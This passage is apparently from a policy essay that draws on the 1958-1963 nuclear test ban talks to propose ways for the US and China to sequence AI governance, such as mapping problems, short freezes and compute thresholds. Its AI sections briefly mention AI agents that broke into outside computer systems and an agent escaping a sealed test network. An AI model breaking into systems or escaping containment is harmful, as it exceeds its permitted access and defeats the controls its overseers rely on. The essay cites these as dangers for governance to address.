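In February 1960 American negotiators proposed to ban all tests that a control system could adequately monitor. The ban would cover underground tests of seismic magnitude 4.75 or above, which they took to mean about 20 kilotons, and joint research would later lower the limit. In March the Soviet side accepted the limit and the research, but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. According to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, the two remaining questions were the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. The leaders were to settle both at their Paris summit in May. On May 1 the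 Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a deal at the summit disappeared.

The approaching summit may have helped the officials narrow their differences. But they had left the last two questions for a single meeting, and one spy flight ruined it.

Under the treaty they nearly signed, the Soviet Union would have unknowingly accepted a limit four times stricter than the American one. Because different rock carries signals differently, magnitude 4.75 later turned out to mean about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only about 2.5 at the main Soviet test site. Supporters of mapping first can cite this as a strong example of a promise about the wrong thing. The joint research might have exposed the mistake in time to correct it, or it might have started another quarrel.

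When John F. Kennedy took office in 1961, the United States wanted 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union and Moscow offered three. On August 30, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb on September 1. It had obviously been preparing for some time. American laboratories were not ready because Washington had not let them buy cable, which might have looked like preparation. The United States managed a small underground test two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

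The informal halt had lasted 34 months, but it gave an advantage to the side that quietly prepared to break it. A panel led by Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of their early research for the new tests during the moratorium. The experience also discredited the format. In November 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to promise any halt before a treaty, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The nuclear powers tested more weapons in 1962 than in any other year.

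### Eleven days in Moscow, 1963

Better data brought the two sides closer on inspections. Seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and Washington reduced its demand to eight to ten inspections. But exploratory talks can also do harm when one side mistakes them for an offer. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, believing he was accepting an American proposal. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviets had come away thinking that two to four would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

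More science would probably not have closed the remaining gap. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

In a speech on June 10, 1963, Kennedy announced a conditional halt to atmospheric tests and new talks in Moscow, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. The halt required little of the United States, because the last large American series had ended seven months earlier, and it did not address inspections. But the speech improved relations at the right moment. Khrushchev called it the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", the Office of the Historian reports. On July 2 he said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and for the first time he did not ask for a moratorium on them.

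The negotiators met in Moscow on July 15. Khrushchev now refused all inspections, which ended hopes for an immediate complete ban, so they worked from a shorter draft that the United States and Britain had published the previous August. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful explosions in exchange for a right to withdraw. The Soviets had also wanted a non-aggression pact but agreed not to make the treaty depend on it. The three governments initialled the text on July 25 and signed it on August 5.

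The Limited Test Ban Treaty took only eleven days to negotiate in 1963 because the negotiators had dropped the ban on underground tests, the one part they could not check from outside. Experts had already identified most of what was easy to check in the summer of 1958. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed a treaty banning tests in the lower atmosphere and the ocean, and Khrushchev rejected it. Over the next four years, governments learned a great deal about earthquakes, which can be hard to distinguish from underground tests, but the treaty they signed required almost none of that knowledge.

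The drawback was that underground testing became routine, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 such tests over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But by then American and Soviet tests no longer caused much fallout, and the public probably cared less about tests it could not see.

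### The same steps at the speed of AI

The test ban took just over five years from the first experts' meeting to the signing. AI changes a lot in much less time.

| Step in the test ban | How long it took or lasted | AI over a similar period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' conference | 7 weeks | Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, 2026, and released a version with safeguards to the public nine weeks later |
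| Technical consensus | 4½ months | Between Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and the first session in New York, AI agents from two companies broke into outside systems |
| Halt in testing | 34 months | In February 2024 the United States and China had not yet held their first official AI talks |
| Whole process | 5 years | In late 2021 OpenAI was a year away from releasing ChatGPT |

Nuclear weapons changed between 1958 and 1963, but the signals from an explosion did not, so the experts' first report was still useful in 1963. By contrast, a list of AI dangers from late 2021 might well have left out agents that break into other companies' computers. Officials therefore have to map AI problems quickly and repeat the work. A pause on new frontier models would also have to be shorter than the three-year pause in bomb tests, because it would be a far larger sacrifice over the same period.

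Governments that spend years on mapping could miss the period when restraint is easiest. In a version of their model with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when a breakthrough in any one round is unlikely. A government risks little by holding back this year if it expects the decisive system in ten years, but it may not dare to if it expects the system next spring. The result also depends on whether careful development is more rewarding than haste in the meantime, which may not be true for AI companies that compete for customers.

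### Mixed sequences for AI

Governments do not have to use the same order for everything. They could freeze one narrow activity for 90 days while their experts talk, and testing the hacking agents mentioned earlier is a good candidate. No developer in either country would test such an agent on a computer connected to the internet, and the experts would compare ways to contain agents. Developers could keep testing in sealed networks, so neither country would lose much ground. The freeze would be hard to check unless an agent escaped and a victim noticed, and neither government would apply it to its own spies.

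The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing suggests that the freeze should have a written end date and continue only if both sides renew it. Each government should also say what preparations it allows during the freeze, so that neither is unprepared when the other resumes.

How much trust a freeze creates depends on how hard it is to keep. Suppose Washington sees a 50% chance that Beijing would accept restraint on larger matters. Suppose also that a willing government would certainly keep the freeze and an unwilling one would keep it half the time. One successful freeze then raises Washington's estimate to 67%, just at the threshold in the trust table, and a second raises it to 80%. But if the freeze is so easy to keep that an unwilling government would do so nine times in ten, one success raises the estimate only to 53%. Passing the threshold would then take seven successful freezes, or about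 21 months.

A less demanding option is to map the problem first, with a fixed date for a decision. Officials would have, say, six months to compare evidence on one danger. By the last day, each government would have to propose a limit, ask for a single extension or announce that it saw no need for a limit. The date needs a consequence, because Eisenhower's one-year promise lapsed and the halt continued informally. The two governments could agree in advance to publish their experts' findings that day, even if they had decided nothing. Keeping the date away from a summit would also protect the technical work from a quarrel between the leaders.

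Negotiators could also set a provisional limit and improve it through joint research, as the 1960 draft would have done. Existing thresholds for training compute are a possible starting point. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy notes that South Korean rules and a Chinese framework both single out models trained with around 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that. But a number of operations, like a seismic magnitude, may not mean the same thing everywhere, because developers with better algorithms can get more capable models from the same amount of compute. Before signing, the two sides should compare what their models can do at the limit and agree on how to adjust it when new results arrive.

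European experts could help with that comparison. In 1958 the network that everyone accepted came from the British delegation, after the American and Soviet proposals were too far apart. Britain was an American ally with its own nuclear weapons, so it was hardly neutral, but its scientists could do the calculations.

Finally, governments could agree at once on whatever each can already check for itself, as they did in the 1963 nuclear test ban. For AI that mostly means public releases and very large training runs. This would be the fastest way to a signed text, but it would leave out the models that companies use only internally, and it could calm the public enough that nobody pressed to include them. The text would therefore need a date for returning to internal models. In the preamble of the 1963 treaty, the three governments promised to keep negotiating on underground tests but set no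 date, and governments did not adopt a treaty covering those tests until 1996.
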